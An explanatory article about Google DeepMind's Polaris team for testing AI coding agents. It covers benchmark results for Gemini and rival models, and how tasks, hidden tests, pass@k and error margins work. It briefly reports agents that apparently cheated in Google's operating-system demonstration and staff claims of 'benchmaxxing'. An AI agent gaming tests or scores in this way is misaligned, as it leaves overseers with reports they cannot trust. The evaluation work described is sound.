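# Google DeepMind's Polaris team: the work of testing AI coding agents and what it pays

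## What Google DeepMind announced in October 2026

Polaris is a team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that designs tests for AI coding agents. A coding agent is an AI model that works on software by itself in many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code. The public learned of the team in October 2026, when Google advertised for engineers to join it. The advertisement spread widely on social media and in the Indian press, mostly because of the pay, which was $550,000 to $1.1 million a year with no degree requirement. The work itself got much less attention, though Google described it briefly in a recruiting post and a job listing.

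### The two posts

Google posted the recruiting notice from the Life at Google account on X. According to The Free Press Journal, Google introduced Polaris as a new team within Google DeepMind whose "complex evaluation frameworks" would shape the future of coding agents. Engineers who joined would be free to prototype architectures and publish research. Google also said it cared about "how you think and build" rather than a candidate's level, which at large technology companies usually means an internal seniority grade.

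On 10 October Tamay Besiroglu, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had earlier co-founded the startup Mechanize, shared the post and added the pay range. He wrote that the team wanted exceptional engineers, required no degree, and cared only about "you being smart and able to solve hard problems", as quoted in NDTV's *Join Google Without Any Degree With Pay Up To Rs 11 Crore*. He said the range was for total compensation, meaning a year's salary, bonus and shares combined, and told readers to ignore the different figure in the job ad. When a reader asked whether the ad was wrong, he replied that its numbers were accurate but left out equity, or company shares, Asianet Newsable reported. Another reader thought Google should correct the listing.

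Besiroglu was sharing an existing post, so Life at Google must have published it by 10 October. None of the three outlets gives the post's date, so it is unclear how long the vacancy had been open before the pay figure began to spread.

According to accounts of the recruiting post, Google itself discounted seniority, but the pay range came from Besiroglu, an employee writing on his own account. The line about degrees, in the form most people read, also came from him. NDTV reports that the job description sets no formal degree requirement either, so the employee and the employer seem to agree on that point.

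### Models, agents and benchmarks

An AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and code to produce text and code. Gemini is Google's family of such models. It also answers questions in the Gemini app, which had more than 950 million monthly users in mid-2026, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a pair of messages to staff from Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind. Gemini 4 was the current generation in October 2026. Google launched a version named Argon that month and a stronger one, Carbon, two weeks later. According to Google's own figures, reported in Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*, Carbon scored 59 on a general index of AI ability, just ahead of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and led in nearly every category that Google listed,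 including coding by agents. Google was using these results to promote Gemini's coding in the same month that it was hiring people to test it.

On its own, a model only turns text into more text. Engineers make it an agent by adding a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, such as a file editor and a command line, and feeds the results of each action back to it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, an engineering post from the data company Snowflake, defines an agent as "a harness plus a model".

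Suppose an engineer wants to let customers download their invoices as a spreadsheet. With the AI tools of a few years ago, the engineer would have opened the relevant file, asked for a few lines of code, pasted them in and worked out what else had to change. Varun Mohan, who leads Google's coding product Antigravity, describes the newer way of working in Google's *How agents are reshaping software engineering*. The engineer writes a description of the whole feature and leaves the agent to work on a rented machine in a data centre. The agent finds where the program produces invoices, writes the new code, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again. The engineer can check on its progress from a phone, and comes back to a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reads before it goes into the product.

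Larger jobs may involve several models or several agents at once. Mohan gives the example of a migration (moving a program from one underlying technology to another) that touches dozens of files. Antigravity can split such a job among agents in separate workspaces, while other agents run the tests and challenge the edits. It can also switch between two models within a single job, so that Carbon plans the work and a faster model, Hydrogen, writes most of the code. Google reports that on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark, this arrangement came close to Carbon's success rate while finishing 19% sooner and using 24% less of the user's quota. Speed and quota use changed because of the harness, the software around the models, which makes it harder to measure Gemini itself by watching an agent work.

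An evaluation measures what a model can do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, so different models can be compared. Snowflake built a small one, SnowPR, from 65 changes its engineers had already made to the company's software. For each task, the agent receives the code from before the change and a description of what to build, and hidden tests check whether its version works. Snowflake gave each agent three attempts at every task, and the most successful agent solved 62 of the 65 at least once. *SWE-Bench Pro* is much larger, with 1,865 problems from 41 codebases under active development. The problems from 11 of those codebases are public, and those from 12 others are private, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the benchmark.

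The recruiting post uses the phrase "evaluation framework", which has no fixed definition and which Google did not define. It would normally include the tasks, the simulated workplace in which the agent acts, and the method of grading.

### The job description

The listing is more specific than the post. According to NDTV, engineers' listed duties are to create tasks that measure how well Gemini performs "long-horizon software engineering" and to start "entirely new projects within DeepMind" to improve Gemini's training data and evaluations.

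"Long-horizon" describes work that would take a skilled person days or weeks, and an agent hundreds of steps or more. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a better example than the invoice feature above, which would hardly qualify. In MirrorCode, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing the original code or using the internet. Epoch AI believes the hardest of these programs would take a human engineer months to rebuild without AI. Agents can already rebuild some of them. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, rebuilt a toolkit for biologists of about 16,000 lines of code. Polaris's task writers will presumably aim for work at least this large, since a task that every agent completes can't be used to tell which agent is better.

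A task here is an instruction to the agent and a way to grade the result. So the first duty is partly ordinary software engineering (choosing a realistic job, setting up the codebase, making sure the job can be done) and partly more like writing an exam.

The second duty in the listing is to help improve the data from which Gemini learns, whereas Life at Google's recruiting post mentioned only evaluation. Polaris is therefore meant to help improve the model as well as measure it. Other teams at the company similarly combine the two jobs. In a comparable 2026 listing, Google DeepMind's *GDM Staff Software Engineer, Agent Data Quality, DeepMind*, the successful applicant builds benchmarks for agents and develops a "data flywheel", a loop in which data from a system's work is used to improve it.

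The promised freedom to "prototype architectures" is harder to match with either duty. In machine learning, "architecture" usually means the internal layout of a model, while a software engineer would more likely mean the design of a program. Here it might mean the design of an agent or of a testing system. It is unclear from the press reports and the quoted parts of the listing which Google meant. Judging by the listing, a new recruit should expect to spend much of the time building tasks.

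Applicants need experience in software development or programming and should be comfortable with AI coding tools. Google prefers people who learn new programming languages and tools quickly and who have designed benchmarks or rubrics (written lists of criteria for scoring work). Experience in programming or mathematics competitions also helps. Designing benchmarks is the closest of these to the team's daily work, but it isn't required, so a strong programmer who has never tested an AI model can apply.

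The three press accounts describe the listing's duties and qualifications but not its formal job title, the office where the engineers would work or the salary range that Besiroglu told people to disregard. A September advertisement for another job, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier AI, Incubation, DeepMind* (2026), suggests what such listings usually include. That job was in Mountain View, California, and paid $174,000 to $252,000 plus an unstated amount of equity. Google asked for a bachelor's degree in a technical subject "or equivalent practical experience". The Polaris listing may have looked similar, but its location and pay may have differed.

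### What is not public

Google has not disclosed how many people work on Polaris, how many it wants to hire, or who leads the team. The only indication of the team's age is the word "new". Besiroglu wrote "we're hiring", which suggests that he belongs to the team or works closely with it, but he did not claim to run it. Koray Kavukcuoglu has led Google DeepMind and overseen the development of Gemini models since August 2026, according to what Pichai and Hassabis told staff, so Polaris presumably reports to him indirectly.

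It is also unclear how Polaris relates to neighbouring teams, because Google has not explained how they divide the work. In Google DeepMind's *Code Research Engineer*, an earlier listing for work on Gemini's coding abilities, a group named Horizons is responsible for the model's performance in code and reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Software Engineer, Gemini Eval Infra, DeepMind* advertises a job on another team, the GenAI Eval Platform, which provides the shared infrastructure for evaluating Google's most advanced models. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* describes a third team, which Google assembled in spring 2026 with the direct involvement of Kavukcuoglu and the company's co-founder Sergey Brin. Polaris could be part of one of these teams, supply tasks to all of them, or be separate.

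The same caution applies to tests that Google has already released. In September, about three weeks before Besiroglu's post, *Google's Android Bench 2.0 tests AI models on complex tasks* (Daws, 2026) reported on a Google benchmark that gives agents multi-day programming jobs for Android, the company's phone operating system. The subject is very close to the one in the Polaris listing, but there is no public link between the two, and the benchmark came out before Google announced the team. The benchmark shows that Google was already building long tests of coding agents, but not whether anyone now on Polaris worked on it.

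By early December 2026 there were no known benchmarks, papers or results under the Polaris name, and no further news of the team's hiring. Google offered recruits the freedom to publish, so the team may yet release what outsiders would learn most from: a sample task, or a paper describing how it grades an agent's work.

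## Why Google wanted better tests of coding

Google spent most of the year before it began hiring for Polaris trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind* that one DeepMind engineer traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Gemini 3, released that November, briefly put Google ahead on general tests. But by August 2026, its models lagged significantly on benchmarks for coding agents, according to Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. A Google spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and agents, and said its teams were focused on doing so.

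### The coding group and the abandoned model

In April, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported that Google's leaders feared falling behind in coding tools and that the company was trying to unite some of its separate coding projects.

Sebastian Borgeaud leads the coding team that Google DeepMind formed the same month. He previously ran pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and code. The team works on long tasks, such as writing new software from scratch. Google formed it partly because its own researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better, according to The Decoder. Brin wrote in a memo that Google must "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and turn its models into "primary developers" of code. He required every Gemini engineer to use the company's internal agents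 for complex jobs. Google also ranked teams by how much they used Jetski, its internal coding tool.

Brin also wanted AI that can improve itself. He told employees that a strong coding agent, combined with AI that handles mathematics and experiments, could eventually do much of the work of AI researchers and engineers. 9to5Google reported that, as of April, AI was already generating 75% of Google's new code, which engineers then approved, up from 50% the previous autumn.

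Google was also relying more on models trained on its private code, which looks very different from the public code that most coding agents learn from. Benchmarks built from open-source projects are probably a poor measure of how well an agent handles Google's code. That would be a good reason to build tests in-house, though Google has not given it as a reason for Polaris.

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June. Bloomberg found that the next Gemini Pro was months late because its coding had fallen short of internal goals, according to The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Google later gave up on 3.5 Pro, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in a story carried by Business Standard, *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*. An analyst quoted there estimated that a training run for such a model can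 cost as much as $400 million. A developer spending that much would want to learn early in training if a model is weak at coding, which requires good tests.

### The Mechanize deal

Google also looked outside the company for people who knew how to build such tests. In August 2026 it was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, a San Francisco startup of about 35 people, as Business Insider first reported and The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* recounted. Its chief executive was Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch AI. Mechanize sold environments in which coding agents learn, each made up of an instruction, a working codebase and a grader that decides whether the agent did the job. AI developers can use the same environments to train a model or to test one. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent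 in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) also lists benchmarks among its work. Under the proposed deal, Google would hire some of the staff and take a non-exclusive licence to the technology rather than buy the company, which would leave Mechanize free to license the technology to others. The $1.5 billion covered the whole arrangement and might be divided among licence fees, salaries, founders and investors. Google had used the same structure in 2025 to hire the founders of Windsurf, including Mohan. Both companies declined to comment on the Mechanize talks, and neither article names the employees who would move. Besiroglu was at Google DeepMind by October, which suggests that some version of the deal went ahead, but the final terms and the number of colleagues who went with him are unclear.

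The only known public link between Polaris and the Mechanize hires is Besiroglu's role in the recruiting. The Next Web wrote that the Mechanize recruits would evaluate and develop Google's models, and the Polaris listing describes much the same work. Polaris may have grown out of the deal, but Google could also have put the Mechanize staff elsewhere.

### Argon's coding scores

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and made it generally available on 13 October, three days after Besiroglu advertised the pay. The announcement post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), presented it as a model for "real-world coding". It had caught up with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks but not on others.

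Google reported that Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, against 74.2% for Opus 5.5. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* gives the same figure for Argon. Argon also came out slightly ahead on CWE-bench, a test of repairing security flaws, according to Hindustan Times. Two weeks after the general release, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reported 26.3% for Argon and 45.5% for Opus 5.5.

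| Benchmark | Maker | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Argon's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Datacurve | 77.9% | 74.2% | +3.7 |
| CWE-bench v1 | Collinear | 68% | 67% | +1 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Cognition | 47.5% | 54.6% | −7.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | 26.3% | 45.5% | −19.2 |

The percentages measure different things in different rows, so the useful comparison is between the two models within each row. A DeepSWE score is the share of attempts that pass, while a FrontierCode score is a weighted total of many criteria, so Argon's 26.3% does not mean it finished about a quarter of the tasks.

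DeepSWE consists of 113 tasks in 91 open-source codebases. Most public benchmarks reuse changes that programmers have already made, so a model may have seen the answers in training. In a talk, *DeepSWE*, Datacurve engineer Shi (2026) explained that the company instead had programmers write new tasks, many for projects they help maintain. The instructions are short, but the reference solutions average about 670 lines of code. Hidden tests check whether the finished software behaves as the instructions require, not how the agent wrote it.

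With FrontierCode, Cognition tries to measure whether the people who maintain a codebase would accept an agent's change. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Suppose an agent adds the invoice download from the earlier example and it works, but the agent wrote new spreadsheet code when the product already had some. The change would pass tests that check only behaviour, but a maintainer might well send it back because the company would have two pieces of code to look after. FrontierCode's criteria cover such faults, as well as unstated requirements that a competent engineer would infer.

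All the companies involved have something to gain. Google sells Argon, published its DeepSWE result and may also have run the test. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an article on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, counts ten of the 19 rows in Google's comparison table for which Google ran Argon itself. It also counts five rows in which Argon trails a rival, so Google did publish some unflattering results. According to Business Today, these included Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Opus 5.5 led with 66.4%. Datacurve sells training data for coding models and helps AI developers track their models on DeepSWE, so it benefits when they take the benchmark seriously.

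Cognition built and ran FrontierCode. It also sells a coding agent, Devin, which competes with Google's Antigravity, so a poor score for Google's model might suit it. But its table shows little sign of favouritism. SWE-2, which appears to be Cognition's own model, fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9% on version 2.0, which put it below Argon. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost 9 to 11 points between versions, while the other six models lost 19 to 27, including 21 for Argon. The harder test therefore mainly separated two leading models from the rest.

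Timing may also matter. Cognition published FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October, so Google could not have tuned Argon to it before release. DeepSWE had been public since at least the start of July, when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was in tenth place. Shi found then that Gemini 3.1 Pro tested its own work much less often than the leading models, so it had fewer chances to catch its mistakes. Argon's rise past Opus 5.5 three months later could reflect real progress, extra attention to this kind of task, or both. A developer can't tell which from the score alone and would need tasks that played no part in building the model.

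Results for newer Gemini models were also mixed. Carbon led in coding by agents on Google's own figures, but Artificial Analysis judged it worse at programming than Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's agent, Claude Code (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). Google then added Hydrogen and, on 18 November, Neon. Willison (2026), a software developer, described on his blog a Google chart that gives Neon 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, Carbon 60 and Hydrogen 54, with no separate score for coding. Google nevertheless recommends Carbon over Neon for the hardest long-horizon projects, so it evidently doesn't regard the general index as a good guide to such work. Cognition's October table includes none of the three.

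### What Google's employees found

Shortly before the launch of Gemini 4, people with direct access to the project told Bloomberg anonymously that the model did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it. They said it struggled with certain coding tasks, and one person singled out front-end design, which determines how an app or website looks and feels. Two thought Google had been "benchmaxxing", an industry word for pursuing good scores at the expense of a useful product.

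Google told Bloomberg it would be inaccurate to say that Gemini 4 was underperforming in areas such as coding. A Google employee familiar with the model's development denied that it struggled with messy, real-world programming, and said there was a "large consensus" inside the company that it was among the best models available. According to the story in Business Standard, some staff expected Gemini to remain behind its rivals in some areas even at its best, while others thought it had caught up.

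After the release, Google said that within the company, code submissions by agents had risen by more than 35% with Argon in Antigravity, and rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change after it has gone in, had fallen by nearly a third. Hindustan Times also relays an example from the Chrome browser team, which used Argon to separate the core handling of web pages from an old folder of browser features and finished months of work in weeks. The folder held some 6 million of the roughly 40 million lines in Chrome's underlying codebase.

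The rise in submissions is weak evidence that the model is good. Google had been ranking teams by their use of its coding tool, and Gemini engineers had been ordered to use agents, so submissions might have gone up anyway. The fall in rollbacks is more persuasive, because engineers have no obvious reason to leave broken code in place. But the comparison is with Google's earlier tools, so it shows only that Argon improved on them. The sceptics were mostly worried about how it compared with Claude and GPT, and the published figures for internal use don't show that.

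Both accounts could be true. Bloomberg's sources were describing a version from before the launch, and Google may have improved it. A model can also be excellent at moving millions of lines of old code and poor at designing a web page. Tests that check only whether software behaves correctly would miss poor design, because an ugly page can still work. Outside Google, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Argon a substantial advance for the company in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, but was not tempted to use it over the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is one person's judgement, although it fits the FrontierCode results better than the DeepSWE ones.

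### The $916.92 operating system

At its developer conference in May 2026, Google said that a team of agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash had built an entire operating system. The job had taken one prompt, a few dozen agents and $916.92 in fees for using the model. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, including the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, published a critique the same week.

They credit Google with disclosing the exact cost and the amount of text the models processed, 2.6 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Many developers who publish such demonstrations leave out the cost. Google also admitted that simple operating systems are a common student project with many public examples, and that its agents might have reproduced one of them.

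But Google did not release the prompt, the finished code or the logs of the run. The "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and Google did not say how many attempts it took to write. Google also did not report any check for copied code, even though it had raised the possibility itself. After the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, the team added safeguards and ran the job again. Google said the final run needed no guidance or corrections from a human, but it didn't define those terms or say whether anyone had approved a step or restarted the run by hand. The $916.92 presumably leaves out the earlier run and the engineers' time, so it is a poor estimate of what another company would pay for a similar result.

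Rabanser and colleagues also question the harness, which gave the agents specialised roles, including one to detect and prevent cheating. If Google fitted it closely to this one job, it might do much worse on another. Their article does not include a response from Google.

They still conclude that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. One commenter objected that this doesn't follow when Google disclosed so little. The objection seems fair, at least about getting stuck, because Google described a system for stopping and restarting stuck agents. It is safer to conclude only that, with enough preparation and the right harness, agents produced something Google was willing to call an operating system. It is not known how well it works, how much of it is original or how often repeat attempts would succeed.

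Outsiders can check a developer's claim most easily when they can repeat the test. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page makes this fairly easy by providing the tasks, the grading programs and the commands for running them, so anyone willing to pay for the model's use can see whether Argon scores close to 77.9%. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reported Google's claim that, in coding work with its own teams, alerts about seriously unwanted behaviour fell by almost 80% with Carbon. Outsiders can't repeat that measurement because no one outside Google has the code, the alerts or the rules that trigger them.

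Polaris will face the same problem. If it publishes its tasks, later models may learn the answers, and the tasks will stop measuring ability. Keeping them secret will make them useful to Google for longer, but outsiders won't be able to check the scores.

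## The parts of a coding-agent test and how a score is computed

A score like Argon's 77.9% on DeepSWE summarizes many separate attempts by an agent. Before calculating it, testers have to decide what the agent sees, which tools it may use, when it must stop and what counts as success. Each of these decisions can change the score by several points. Polaris engineers will presumably make many of them for Gemini.

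### One run from start to finish

Suppose a tester wants to turn the invoice download from the earlier example into a task. The tester first picks a commit, a saved state of the codebase, from just before the company's engineers added the feature. To create the environment, the tester puts that code and the libraries and databases it needs into a container, a sealed-off imitation of a computer that starts in the same state every time. The instruction is a short text asking for a spreadsheet download with one row per invoice. The grader here is a program that runs tests on the finished code. Epoch AI describes the same three parts in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where each task is a folder holding an instruction, a container and a test script.

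The tester freezes the code at one commit so that every agent starts from the same place and none can look up the answer. In Snowflake's SnowPR, the project's recorded history stops just before the real change. These environments take a lot of work to build and run. A SnowPR task in C++ needs 32 GB of memory and about 21,700 build steps before the agent starts. Sometimes testers can't get an environment to work and leave the task out. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, so its scores were not strictly comparable with scores on the full set.

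Once the environment is running, the harness passes the instruction to the model, which replies with a first action, perhaps a search for the word "invoice". The model and harness then exchange actions and results for dozens or hundreds of rounds. Commercial harnesses can be awkward for testing because, according to Terminal-Bench (2025), some repeatedly prompt a user for approval, and Claude Code works only with Anthropic's models. The benchmark's developers therefore wrote their own harness, Terminus, which works without supervision and accepts models from any company.

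The run ends when the agent declares the job finished or reaches a limit. Testers can limit the run's time, number of steps, text output or cost. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and the leading models rarely run out of time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets a maximum of 500 turns for a benchmark of office work.

Memory and processing power are limits too, although score tables seldom list them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment in which engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource settings and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. The score was 6 points higher with unlimited resources than with the strictest limits, partly because fewer containers crashed. Generous limits also let agents succeed by methods that strict limits rule out. In one statistics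 task, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages, and with little memory the container crashes before they have written any of the solution. Models that write the mathematics from scratch avoid this crash. A tester could reasonably choose either limit, but an agent's score under one is weak evidence of how it would do under the other.

### Hidden tests

When the agent stops, the grader examines the agent's code. Most benchmarks built from real software changes follow the method of SWE-bench, which came out in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Programmers who add a feature usually add tests for it at the same time. The benchmark's makers hide those tests from the agent. The tests fail on the old code because the feature isn't there yet. After the agent finishes, the grader runs them along with older tests that the code already passed. The attempt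 succeeds only if both sets of tests pass.

For the invoice task, a new test might create a customer with three invoices, request the download, and check that the file has three rows with the right amounts. An older test might check that customers can't open one another's invoices. The older tests check for broken features because an agent can easily get a new feature working by rewriting shared code and break something else.

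SnowPR has 676 tests of new behaviour (about 10 per task) and 2,890 older tests (about 44 per task). An agent that fails even one of a task's tests scores zero for that task. Before Snowflake accepts a task, it confirms that the engineers' real change passes the tests and that an empty change fails.

Hidden tests cost little to run and nearly always give the same result for the same code, but they can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. Hidden tests also miss faults like the duplicated spreadsheet code.

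Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a grader that first checks each solution against a list of "blockers", faults for which a maintainer would refuse the change outright. A solution with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it gets a weighted total from a rubric. Cognition publishes two percentages for the same attempts, this score and the share of solutions without blockers.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

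An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because models choose their words partly at random. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two harnesses. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which attempt the researchers counted. Turning the models' randomness setting to zero did not remove the variation.

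Most testers therefore make several attempts at each task and summarise them with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one success.

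An agent that attempts a task three times and succeeds once has a pass@1 of 1 − 2/3, or one third, because two of its three attempts failed. Its pass@3 is 1 − 0/1, or 100%, because there is only one possible group of three attempts and it includes the success. The benchmark's overall score is the average across its tasks.

The same work can thus score 33% or 100%. Pass@1 better reflects the experience of someone who gives an agent a job and uses whatever comes back. Pass@3 suits someone who can run the agent three times and tell which result is right, which is much harder without the hidden tests. Artificial Analysis reports pass@1, calculated over all its repeats. Cognition averages five runs at each effort setting (how much a model reasons before it acts) and publishes the highest average. That probably raises every model's score slightly, since the highest of several noisy averages tends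 to be high partly by luck.

### What 62 out of 65 can show

Even a small benchmark like SnowPR requires a lot of selection. Snowflake drew its largest batch of candidates from the 13,965 changes its engineers had merged in one month. Simple rules reduced these to 4,218 that altered Java code and added at least one test of new behaviour. A language model then scored each change for the reasoning it required and for whether its tests could grade it fairly. AI agents inspected 384 of the highest-ranked candidates and approved 84, and people reviewed every task built from those. The remaining tasks came from smaller searches.

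The language model helped choose tasks but had no part in grading. That was probably wise, because in a later round the pass rates it predicted barely correlated with the measured ones (0.18, where 1 would be perfect). The filtering also removed changes that a written description could not fully specify, which make up a good deal of an engineer's ordinary work, so doing well on SnowPR shows that an agent can do clearly described jobs with good tests.

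Snowflake tested seven agents, four using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and three using the smaller Haiku 5.5. The best agent solved 62 of 65 tasks at least once in three attempts, a pass@3 of 95.4%. That figure alone gives little idea of how reliable the agent is, because its pass@1 could be anywhere from 32%, if it solved each of the 62 tasks only once, to 95%, if it solved them on every attempt.

There is also sampling error, because Snowflake could have picked another 65 changes and got a different result. The textbook margin of error would run from about 90% to just over 100%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this and works better for small samples with scores near 0 or 100%. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of tasks and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

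(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 62/65 and n = 65, this gives 92.9% plus or minus 5.6 points, or about 87% to 98%. The calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of similar work, which is a generous assumption because Snowflake chose them carefully.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks is somewhat easier, because only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If the agents were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Five disagreements would all favour the same agent about 6% of the time, and six about 3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, then, the agent that solved 62 tasks can be called better than a rival that solved 56 or fewer, but a rival that solved 59 might be just as good. That gap of six tasks, or about 9 percentage points, is enough only if the rival solved nothing that the leader missed.

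More attempts per task would reduce the effect of luck on each task's result, but would not make up for having few tasks. Snowflake reports that changes spanning Java and C++ passed in 55% of trials, compared with 80% for Java alone. Only two SnowPR tasks span both languages, so the 55% reflects just those two changes, no matter how many times the agents tried them. Polaris may well have the same problem, since long tasks like FrontierCode's are expensive to write and Polaris's benchmarks will probably be small as a result.

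The agent that solved 62 was an experimental mode of Cortex Code, Snowflake's own coding agent, running Opus 5. Its rivals included Claude Code and Cursor. Snowflake picked the tasks, ran the trials and uses SnowPR to develop Cortex Code, so it may have fitted its harness to these tasks more closely than its competitors could. Outsiders can't check, because the code is private. Snowflake's claim is fairly modest, though. It says that with Opus 5, the experimental mode matched the pass rate of Claude Code and Cursor at a lower cost.

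### Three scores for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic reported a score of 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. ASCII.jp's *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表 40％低コストになり、OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」を一部で上回る* reproduces the table containing that score, and Google used the same score when it compared Argon with its rivals. Artificial Analysis measured 59.6%. Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, lists 64.8% on the leaderboard in its *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

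All three scores are for the same 66 tasks, so the choice of tasks can't explain the difference. Chance can explain some of it, but probably not the whole gap of 6.8 points. Artificial Analysis makes three attempts at each task, 198 in total, so its 59.6% corresponds to 118 successes. Anthropic's percentage would correspond to about 131. Snorkel AI puts the run-to-run margin for its own score at 3.1 points. Anthropic's score is within that margin and Artificial Analysis' is below it, though Artificial Analysis' score has a margin too.

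The rest probably comes from the settings, and the harness is a likely cause. On the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI, and 78.2% in Terminus 2. OpenAI itself reported 88.0%, according to R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), so the model's three scores span nearly 10 points. A developer's own harness is not always the best for its model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% in Claude Code, but 82.7% when Anthropic ran it in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness.

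Snorkel AI's run of Opus 5.5 used Claude Code at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis aims to test all models under identical conditions, which makes comparisons fairer but may mean that a model isn't tested with the set-up that suits it best. The scores alone don't show how much of the gap came from the harness, the effort setting or the computing resources.

One might suspect Anthropic of inflating its own result, but the other models in its table give little support for that.

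| Model | Anthropic's table | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | Cost of the leaderboard run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4% | 64.8% | $4,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 58.2% | $3,300 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 57.9% | $6,200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 53.9% | $6,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 37.3% | $2,500 |

Anthropic's figures for the two OpenAI models are almost the same as the leaderboard's, and its figures for two of its own older models are lower than the leaderboard's. Only Anthropic's newest model scores higher in Anthropic's table than on the leaderboard, and the difference is less than the margin of error.

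The benchmark's version also affects the score. GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 scored 73.2% on the original 2.0 release in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 5 points lower than on version 2.1, for which the maintainers had repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Under Terminal-Bench's current numbering, testers must run the agents again when the first number changes, for example because the maintainers added tasks or altered time limits. If only the second number changes, they can regrade the agents' existing work.

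Small leads mean little when scores are this noisy. Anthropic recommends doubting any gap under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* had Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Kimi's two-point lead over Carbon amounts to four more successes in 198 attempts.

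### Cost as a second axis

Many testers now plot scores against cost, because agents with similar scores can cost very different amounts to run. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 58.2%. Sol's run cost about $600 and Astra's $3,300, or roughly $9 and $50 per task, including any repeat attempts. Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points higher than either, at about $71 per task. Whether the higher score is worth the price depends on how much trouble a failure causes. A company that loses an engineer's afternoon each time an agent fails might pay for Opus, while one with thousands of easily checked jobs would probably choose Sol.

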